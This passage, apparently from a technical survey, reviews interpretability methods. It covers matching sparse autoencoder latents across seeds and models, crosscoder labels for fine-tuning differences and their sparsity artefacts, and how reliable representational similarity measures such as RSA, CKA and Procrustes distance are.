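| Method | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|
| Transport, latents weighted by squared activation | 15.0 |
| Transport, all latents weighted equally | 1.5 |
| One-to-one matching | 1.1 |
| Share of latents matched to their nearest neighbour | 6.9 |

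A researcher using equal weights or one-to-one matching would find no clear difference between the topics. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that the methods estimate different quantities, so the table does not show that weighted transport is the most sensitive. More than half of the difference under weighted transport arose because the topics changed how strongly each latent was active, which changes its weight. The rest arose because the topics changed which latents fire together.

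The topic difference did not clearly extend to the other three models, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. With ten seeds per model, all three confidence intervals included zero. Another pattern was more consistent across these models and two dictionary sizes. The strongest latents, which held half of the total squared activation, accounted for 16 to 29% of the cost, while the weakest, which held only a tenth, accounted for 28 to 40%. Disagreement between seeds is therefore concentrated in latents that contribute little to the reconstruction.

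### SAEs that match but do not transfer

A direct test of whether an SAE's features exist in another model is to run the SAE on that model's activations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, took nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds and trained a separate SAE on each. At least 99% of the latents in the middle layers had a decoder match above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. But when McCann ran one copy's SAE on another copy's activations, the reconstruction in most layers was worse than always predicting the average activation.

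McCann then fitted a rotation from one copy's activations to the other's, as is done when computing Procrustes distance. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. McCann concludes that the copies have the same features in rotated coordinates.

The decoder matches do not fit this account. If one copy's activations are a random rotation of another's, its SAE's decoder vectors should be rotated too. The best matches in the original coordinates would then be near chance, about 0.18 for 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, not 0.91. A likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same weights and moved little during training. They trained on only about 65,000 distinct tokens, and McCann does not say whether their starting weights differed. Repeating the experiment with different starting weights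 would show whether this explanation is right.

The recovery after rotation is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a smaller model that McCann studied, an SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that the SAE has found the other model's features.

The activations of individual latents are a better test. McCann ran one SAE on the activations of two Pythia copies for the same text and correlated each latent's activations between the copies. The average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation, depending on the layer, and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. With the rotation, 15 to 51% of the latents had a correlation above 0.5. For the smaller model, McCann also measured a baseline correlation within a single model, which was 0.96 to 1.00, compared with 0.27 to 0.74 between rotated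 models. So a rotation recovers part of the correspondence between latents, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest.

### Correlated activations across model families

Across model families, researchers can compare only activations. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, is meant to capture the same feature in all four. On the same text, a latent's activations in different models correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of latents matched after training separate SAEs.

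This does not show that the separate SAEs had missed features common to the models, because SharedSAE's training rewards agreement by requiring each model's code to reconstruct the activations of the other three. But the agreement reduced accuracy only slightly, since SharedSAE kept 96.6% of the variance that the separate SAEs explained. The descriptions of its latents also transferred between models, although the training did not directly reward this.

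SPARC, an earlier method for sharing a dictionary, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when the active latents were selected jointly for all four models, but lower correlations when they were selected separately for each model. Joint selection forces the models to have zeros in the same places, which raises the correlation even if separate selection would have picked different latents. With separate selection, Gemma used only about a quarter of SPARC's dictionary, while the other models used most of it.

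## Which features persist between layers or appear in fine-tuning

Studies match latents between seeds by the cosine between their decoder vectors, and the same score can trace a feature from one layer of a model to the next. The relative length of two decoder vectors can suggest which features a model gained in fine-tuning. Both scores require only the dictionaries' weights. When researchers checked them against experiments that change a model's activations and measure the effect, the scores often identified the wrong latents.

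### Tracing a feature from one layer to the next

Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Part of that output comes from the layer's MLP, a network that processes each token separately. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) links latents at different points in the model if their decoder vectors have high cosine similarity, and uses the links to map where features appear, persist and disappear.

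In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested whether such links identify the latents that affect one another. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-160M: one on the residual stream before layer 8 (state latents), one on the output of layer 8's MLP (update latents) and one on the residual stream after layer 8 (target latents).

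1. Run the model on 20 million tokens and collect triples in which a state latent $s$ and an update latent $u$ are active and the MLP changes a target latent $t$. Discard triples that occur too rarely.
2. Score each triple by how much more active $t$ is when $s$ and $u$ occur together than their separate averages suggest:
$$\frac{\mathbb E[t\mid s,u]-\mathbb E[t\mid s]-\mathbb E[t\mid u]+\mathbb E[t]}{\operatorname{std}(t)}.$$
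3. On tokens where $s$ and $u$ are both active, subtract $u$'s contribution from the MLP output and compute $t$ again.
4. Count the effect as strong if the average of $t$ changes by at least two of its standard deviations, in either direction.

Of the 262,735 triples that remained after filtering, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, the target's decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both the state latent's and the update latent's. In 62.1%, both similarities were below 0.4. Both cutoffs come from Paulo and Belrose's work on matching latents between seeds.

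A high cosine still made a strong effect more likely. Of the 3,211 triples with an update–target cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 13.8% of the rest. A cutoff of 0.7 would wrongly include 957 triples and miss 35,871 strong effects. Lowering it to 0.5 would recover only about a tenth of the strong effects. The 70.2% may overstate how well cosine predicts strong effects, because the filtering had already removed latents that rarely fire together, which a method based only on weights can't do.

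The definition of a strong effect also matters. These SAEs have 33,024 latents, with 100 active at a time, so the average firing rate is 0.3%. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula suggests, a latent that fires at this rate with constant strength $a$ has a standard deviation of about $0.055a$, and an 11% change in its activation would count as strong. A stricter criterion would leave fewer strong effects, and cosine might miss a different share of them.

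In Gemma 3 4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring of 231,198 triples. Of the 12,139 strong effects, 53.6% had both the update–target and state–target cosines below 0.7, and 18.9% had both below 0.4. When they ranked triples by cosine instead of applying a cutoff, the top 30,000 by update–target cosine included 68.2% of the strong effects, while the top 30,000 by state–target cosine included 13.8%. A random 30,000 would include about 13%, so the state–target cosine was almost useless here. The update–target cosine was much more useful for ranking than the cutoff results suggest.

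### Why dissimilar latents can affect each other

The direct effect of an earlier latent $u$ on a later latent $t$ depends on the inner product of $u$'s decoder vector with $t$'s encoder vector. The cosine between their decoder vectors leaves out $t$'s encoder vector, which determines when $t$ fires. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) use the decoder-encoder inner product to find which latents feed into a later one. They also found that a feature's direction often drifts considerably between layers, even while the feature remains strong.

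Activation thresholds can make a small contribution decisive. Suppose a target latent fires when its input exceeds 1, and the state and update latents contribute 0.6 each. Together they contribute 1.2, so the target fires. Removing either one switches the target off, even if neither resembles it.

Droste and colleagues suggest that many strong effects arise from a state and an update acting together. But their main experiment removes only the update, so it doesn't show that the state was necessary. In a smaller experiment, removing state latents instead had a strong effect on the update latent in 91.9% of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs. The state therefore often influences what the MLP adds, at least among pairs selected for a strong association.

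### How a crosscoder labels latents

Fine-tuning turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into a chat model that answers questions. To find what this adds, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a single sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models. It reads both models' activations for an input and produces one code, but each latent $j$ has a separate decoder vector for each model:

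$$h^{\text{base}}\approx c^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}\approx c^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $f_j$ is the latent's activation. If the latent is useful only for the chat model, training should shrink its base vector towards zero. The relative length of the two vectors gives the label:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

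A latent whose base and chat vectors are equally long scores 0.5, and one with no base vector scores 1. The usual cutoff for "chat-only" is 0.9, which means the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector.

When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the latents formed three clear groups: base-only, shared and chat-only. Of the million latents, between four and five thousand were specific to each model. These looked like features that fine-tuning had removed or added, although most were hard to interpret.

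### How the sparsity penalty makes shared latents look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these labels can be artefacts of training. The original crosscoder keeps its codes sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds $\mu f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the training loss for each latent. The penalty deliberately adds the two lengths. According to *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), this encourages exclusive latents, and none appear if the penalty instead uses the length of the two vectors concatenated.

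The penalty can erase a weak base vector, an effect that Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature always appears with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If a latent contributes an amount $r$ to a model where the feature's true strength is $A$, the loss is $(A-r)^2+\mu r$, which is smallest at $r=A-\mu/2$. The penalty therefore subtracts $\mu/2$ from the latent's contribution to each model. With $\mu=0.4$, the contributions become 0.8 and 0.1, so $\Delta=0.94$ and the latent counts as chat-only, even though the base model also has the feature. If the true base strength were 0.2 or less, the base vector would shrink to zero.

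In the other mechanism, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature with two latents. Suppose a shared latent has activation $\alpha$ and vectors $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$. Replace it with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with activation $\alpha$ and one of the two vectors. The reconstructions are identical, and so is the penalty:

$$\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right)=\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+0\right)+\alpha\left(0+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

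The loss does not favor one shared latent over two separate ones. BatchTopK crosscoders are less prone to this problem because they limit the number of active latents, and the separate pair uses two instead of one. They also have no penalty that directly shrinks decoder vectors.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in an L1 crosscoder where a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Some latents labelled chat-only may therefore represent a feature that the base model already had and that the chat model uses on different inputs.

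### Testing the labels

To check the labels, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that fits those activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\left\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\right\|^2.$$

They computed $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ the same way and took the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, which is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. They also computed the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction error, which reveals shrinkage, and for its reconstruction, which reveals decoupling.

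They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on each of five pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents labelled as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. A label is counted as false if the ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
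| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |

The evidence that chat training added thousands of features to Gemma 2 2B is therefore much weaker than the L1 labels suggest. Even the labels that are not false by this criterion are doubtful, because only 201 of the 3,176 latents had both ratios below 0.4.

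A causal test that relies on neither score supports the correction. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidate latents with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest $\Delta$ did no better than the other half. But ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling identified a subset that worked almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

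With all latents included, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap near the start of a response, so they had captured the difference between the models about equally well. The L1 crosscoder mainly failed at labelling its latents. But over whole responses, the reconstruction errors of both crosscoders contained at least as much of the difference as their latents did.

### Missing exclusive features

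BatchTopK reduces false labels, but the 0.9 cutoff can then miss real differences. Among the 3,176 Gemma latents with the highest $\Delta$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the 134 that passed the cutoff. Training also favours shared latents because, as Minder and colleagues explain, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total more than one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model.

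The bias matters more when the models are less closely related. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. In the 500 latents most biased towards Llama, the Qwen vector was still typically about an eighth as long as the Llama vector. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model, which recovered more of the exclusive features in synthetic data but usually produced more false positives too. In the real models, steering experiments suggested that the reserved latents were more often exclusive than those chosen by relative length.

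Relative length also does not measure direction. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The three clear groups did not appear, and the decoder vectors of some latents counted as shared pointed in opposite directions.

### Tracking features while an image model trains

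CKA can also show that a model has changed without identifying which features changed. Suppose a layer represents ten uncorrelated features with equal variance in ten perpendicular directions, and training replaces three of them. With many inputs, CKA between the old and new layers is 0.7, whichever three were replaced.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, compared CKA with feature tracking in a small 12-layer image Transformer. They trained SAEs on different layers at many points during training. To track a latent to another layer or training point, they applied its original SAE to the activations there and searched for its best match in the SAE trained on those activations. They compared each result with the original latent's activations on the same images, using Spearman correlation, and kept the higher score.

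With layer 8 after one pass through the training data as the starting point, CKA followed the general trend of training but did not distinguish between that layer's latents, which had very different histories. Across the whole study, features that moved usually shifted to earlier layers, mostly early in training. At most about 4% of features from any starting point moved deeper.

The evidence about individual features is weaker than that from the causal tests on language models. Järve and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with other seeds or remove any latents to test their effects. They set each latent's detection threshold at half its second-highest similarity score, so a latent whose best match elsewhere is only 0.1 would count as present wherever its score exceeds 0.05. Some features may appear to move or vanish because two SAEs divided similar activations differently. Training a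 second SAE at the same point would show how often this happens.

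## A case where the choice of inputs mattered more than the measure

Experiments on a model's activations can show that a similarity score has picked out the wrong latents. Studies of whole representations rarely have such a check, because nobody knows how similar the representations really are. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski avoided this problem by studying the acoustic layout of vowels, which is already known. They found that changing which vowels they compared could affect a result more than switching between RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance did.

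### A layout known in advance

The vocal tract resonates at certain frequencies, called formants. The two lowest depend on how high the tongue is and how far back it sits, and plotting vowels by these two frequencies puts each vowel category in its own region. Phoneticians have documented this layout since the 1950s. Standard signal processing recovers it from a recording, so researchers know the distances between vowels before running any of the models under test.

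Khaous and Wisniewski used recordings of read speech in 15 languages, with between 5 vowel categories (Spanish) and 28 (English). For each of 27 representations, the procedure was as follows:

1. Find every vowel in the recordings and average the activations over its duration.
2. Average again over all instances of a category, which leaves one row per category.
3. For the reference, take the median of each of the two formants over the same instances.
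4. Compute RSA between the two, using cosine distance for the representation, Euclidean distance for the formants and Spearman correlation.

They fixed two points on the scale to make the scores interpretable. The lower point is the median score of nine untrained networks, and the upper is the score of the reference compared with itself.

| Representation | Median RSA | Position between the two fixed points |
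|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 1.000 | 100% |
| Models pretrained on speech or music | 0.900 | 80% |
| Hand-designed spectral features | 0.854 | 71% |
| Neural audio codecs (networks that compress sound) | 0.842 | 68% |
| Raw measurements of four formants | 0.757 | 51% |
| Untrained networks | 0.502 | 0% |
| An image model given pictures of the sound | 0.330 | −35% |

The pretrained models lead the spectral features by 0.047, or 9.4% of the scale. The raw formants score poorly even though two of them define the reference. A representation can therefore contain the information and still score low because of how it scales its values and which distance the analyst uses.

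### Where the three measures agreed

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the 27 representations similarly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Without the untrained networks and the image model, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, which means much of the agreement came from the easy distinction between trained and untrained networks. As a share of each measure's scale, the pretrained models' lead over the spectral features was 9.4% for RSA, 8.7% for CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes distance.

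The choice of distance within RSA did affect some conclusions. Khaous and Wisniewski also asked whether RSA and CKA scores change at different rates with the number of categories. They tested five combinations of set sizes and number of dimensions kept, using both cosine and Euclidean distance. In four of the five, the answer depended on the distance. Only Euclidean distance gave a clear difference in two of these, and only cosine distance did in the other two. These results concern how the measures behave rather than how the models are ordered, so they do not overturn the agreement above. But the choice of distance also changed the gap between self-supervised models and spectral features by a factor of 1.8.

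### Which vowels, and how many

English has enough vowel categories to test the effect of choosing among them. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of these categories at each of several sizes and measured the gap between HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, and one set of spectral features. The estimates in the last column below assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution.

| Categories compared | Average gap | Standard deviation between subsets | Subsets that would put the spectral features ahead |
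|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 1% |
| 28 | 0.059 | only one set | none |

Two analysts who each picked five categories at random would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, although the gap they were trying to measure is 0.0545. Using all 28 categories instead of 5 changed the average gap by only 0.005.

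Because the layout is known, we can tell that a five-vowel subset that puts the spectral features ahead gives the wrong answer about English vowels as a whole. The result may still be right for those five vowels, so the mistake is generalizing from them to the rest.

The finding that the number of categories does not matter needs a similar qualification, because it describes averages over hundreds of subsets. Those averages should be close to the result for the full set whatever the size of the subsets. An analyst has only one subset, and its size largely determines how far its gap is likely to be from the average.

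Merging categories also has a different effect from leaving some out. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest gained 0.03. A strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224.

Real languages tend to spread their vowels out, so random subsets might be unrealistic. Keeping only subsets about as spread out as the vowels of the 15 languages lowered the standard deviation at five categories from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still about twice the gap. An analyst also could not easily spot a misleading subset in advance, because four statistics describing how a subset covers the vowel plane explained only 10% of the variance in the gap.

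### Values and rankings

Composition had the largest estimated effect on the gap between pretrained models and spectral features, but it is uncertain whether it mattered more than the other choices. With 14 categories, the gap spanned 10.7% of the scale across the middle half of the subsets. Varying the minimum vowel length between 0 and 100 milliseconds moved the gap by 8.6%, and changing the distance moved it by 7.2%. The 95% interval for the effect of vowel length runs from −4% to 21%, which easily includes the 10.7% for composition. In Polish, the only language where spectral features were ahead, changing the minimum length reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

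For rankings, the measure could matter more than the vowels. These are rank correlations for the 16 representations in English:

| What changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The subset, with 20 categories | 0.92 |
| The subset, with 14 categories | 0.84 |
| The measure, from RSA to Procrustes distance | 0.64 |
| The subset, with 5 categories | 0.31 |

The choice of vowels changed the order of the models more than the choice of measure did, but only when the vowel sets were small. Such small sets occur in practice, since Spanish has only five categories in these data and Mandarin has seven. Rankings of languages were less stable than rankings of models. When the distance changed, the new order of the 15 languages by average score correlated at only 0.43 with the original order.

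The choice of layer affected the comparison too. Most of the speech models have 25 layers and the spectral features have one, so reporting each at its best layer favours the models. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this accounts for 46% of the reported margin. They repeated this test on images generated from known factors, where the reference is exact. The image network ResNet-50 scored 0.731 at its best layer, compared with 0.693 for raw pixels. When all the networks were compared at the same relative depth, ResNet-50 fell to 0.605, and raw pixels scored higher than all three trained networks.

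### How far a result on vowels carries over

Composition probably has a large effect only in studies with few rows, each averaging many inputs. Five categories give only ten distances, so replacing one category changes four of them. Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that the variation between subsets would become negligible if each vowel instance had its own row, and the main part of this prediction held. A random choice among thousands of photographs should therefore matter much less. The results on composition also come only from English speech.

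A systematic choice of inputs can still matter when every row is a single input, as it did with the few images behind the block structure in ResNets. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a simple case. Four neurons have preferred directions 90 degrees apart on a circle. Each responds with the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or with zero if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by 45 degrees gives another code, from which a linear readout recovers the stimulus just as well.

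Suppose we compare the two codes using four stimuli that match the preferred directions of the original neurons. Each stimulus activates one neuron in the original code and two in the rotated code, and the linear CKA is $2/\sqrt6\approx0.82$. If we shift all four stimuli by 22.5 degrees, the inner products are the same in both codes, so CKA is exactly 1 and doesn't detect the difference in geometry.

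For ordinary image models, the broad order of model pairs by similarity seems fairly stable across image collections. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured the similarity of many pairs of models on different collections. The scores from two collections had an average correlation of 0.76 and were least consistent among models trained on labels.

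### Judging measures by several tests

Agreement between RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance does not show that any of them is right. Researchers could use the vowel layout to test which measure best recovers a known geometry, but Khaous and Wisniewski did not try this, because they expect the answer to depend on the vowels chosen. Other studies have judged measures against the networks' behavior or how the networks were trained.

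*ReSi* extends the approach of Ding and colleagues to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs. Two of its tests use ten networks that differ only in random seed, and check whether representations are further apart when the networks' accuracy or individual outputs differ more. Three check whether a measure can group networks by how their training data were altered: by randomising labels, adding shortcut clues to the answer, or adding modified copies of the inputs. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

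These are the results for BERT on film reviews. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect. The neighbour overlap here is the Jaccard version.

| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Neighbour overlap | Best of all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.35, uniformity difference |
| Individual outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 | 0.56, rank similarity |
| Randomised labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.99, aligned cosine |
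| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64, three neighbour measures |
| Modified copies | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.62, distance correlation |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00, PWCCA |

PWCCA ranks first at ordering layers but near the bottom at tracking accuracy. Uniformity difference, which ranks first at tracking accuracy, compares only how evenly two representations spread out their inputs. It doesn't use the position of each input, so it can't show that two networks represent the same things. Across all tests, CKA ranks first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for graph models.

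Preprocessing can matter as much as the measure. Scaling both matrices to norm one before computing Procrustes distance lowered its score on randomised labels from 0.86 to 0.49.

The tests of accuracy and outputs assume that networks that behave differently also differ in their last hidden layer, but the difference could be in the classifier on top. The tests with altered training data assume that training changed the representation in the intended way. The benchmark includes checks of the networks' behaviour, but two networks that behave identically can still work differently inside. The correlations for accuracy and outputs come from only 45 pairs of networks, so small differences between measures may be noise.

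None of the more recent measures is best overall. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combined several layers of each network into one table of relations among inputs before computing CKA. This raised the correlation with accuracy differences from −0.06 to 0.43 on BERT, the highest of any measure tested, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.17 on ResNet18. Combining layers from across the network worked best on the accuracy test, while combining the deepest layers worked best on the test of individual outputs. Choosing layers separately for each test may give the combined measures an advantage over single-layer measures.

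### Behaviour or family resemblance

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues judged similarity measures only by how well they matched the models' behaviour. They trained a linear classifier on each of 19 vision models, compared the models' answers and errors on 20 data sets, and correlated these behavioural similarities with the similarities between the models' representations.

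In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a measure separates families of models, such as convolutional networks and Transformers, trained with or without labels. Their score, $d'$, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. Wu and colleagues later extended the comparison to CKA and CCA on the same 35 models. The table combines their figures with those of Bo and colleagues.

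| Measure | Correlation with behaviour | $d'$ between model families |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 2.96 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| RSA | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| CCA | 0.22 | 1.55 (PWCCA) |

Procrustes distance ranks first on behaviour, but RSA and CKA rank above it on families. Linear predictivity and CCA do poorly on both. However, Pasad found that PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, was the most reliable indicator of how well layers of speech models worked for particular tasks.

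The two criteria also conflict. Bo and colleagues found that behaviour clearly separated trained from untrained models but barely separated convolutional networks from Transformers, with a $d'$ of at most 0.61. A measure that followed behaviour perfectly would therefore separate these architectures poorly. *Measuring the Measures* acknowledges that its criterion relies on human intuitions about which models belong together, and that models from different families may in fact develop similar representations.

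The behavioural criterion has limits too. It assumes that a linear classifier reads out the information a model would use. Some of the correlation may also come from the easy distinction between trained and untrained models, as some of the agreement between measures did in the vowel study. More fundamentally, models can behave similarly without having similar representations, so a measure that gives two such models a low score has not necessarily failed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that models with very similar representations almost always performed similarly, but that models with dissimilar representations often did too.

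### Combining several measures

If each measure captures something different, combining them might work better than choosing one. Wu and colleagues did this with a method from genetics called similarity network fusion:

1. For each measure, build a table of similarities between all pairs of models.
2. Turn each table into a network that keeps only each model's links to its five nearest neighbours.
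3. Update each table repeatedly by passing the average of the other tables through its own network of neighbours. This strengthens links that several measures support and weakens isolated ones.
4. Average the updated tables.

The fused table separated the model families with a $d'$ of 12.42, compared with 3.95 for the best single measure. On brain scans, it separated visual regions with a $d'$ of 21.45.

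These figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because $d'$ can rise without any new information. If similarities are 0.7 and 0.8 within families and 0.5 and 0.6 between families, $d'$ is 4. Applying an S-shaped curve that turns these four values into 0.881, 0.998, 0.002 and 0.119 raises $d'$ to 15 without changing the order of the pairs. Fusion sharpens clusters in a similar way. Running the same steps on several copies of one measure would show how much of the gain comes from combining different measures.

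Sharpening may not be the whole explanation, because the fused table also best reproduced the known early-to-late order of the visual regions, as measured by a score that depends only on ranks. But a fused score does not show which property makes two models similar, and Wu and colleagues say researchers still need the individual measures for that.
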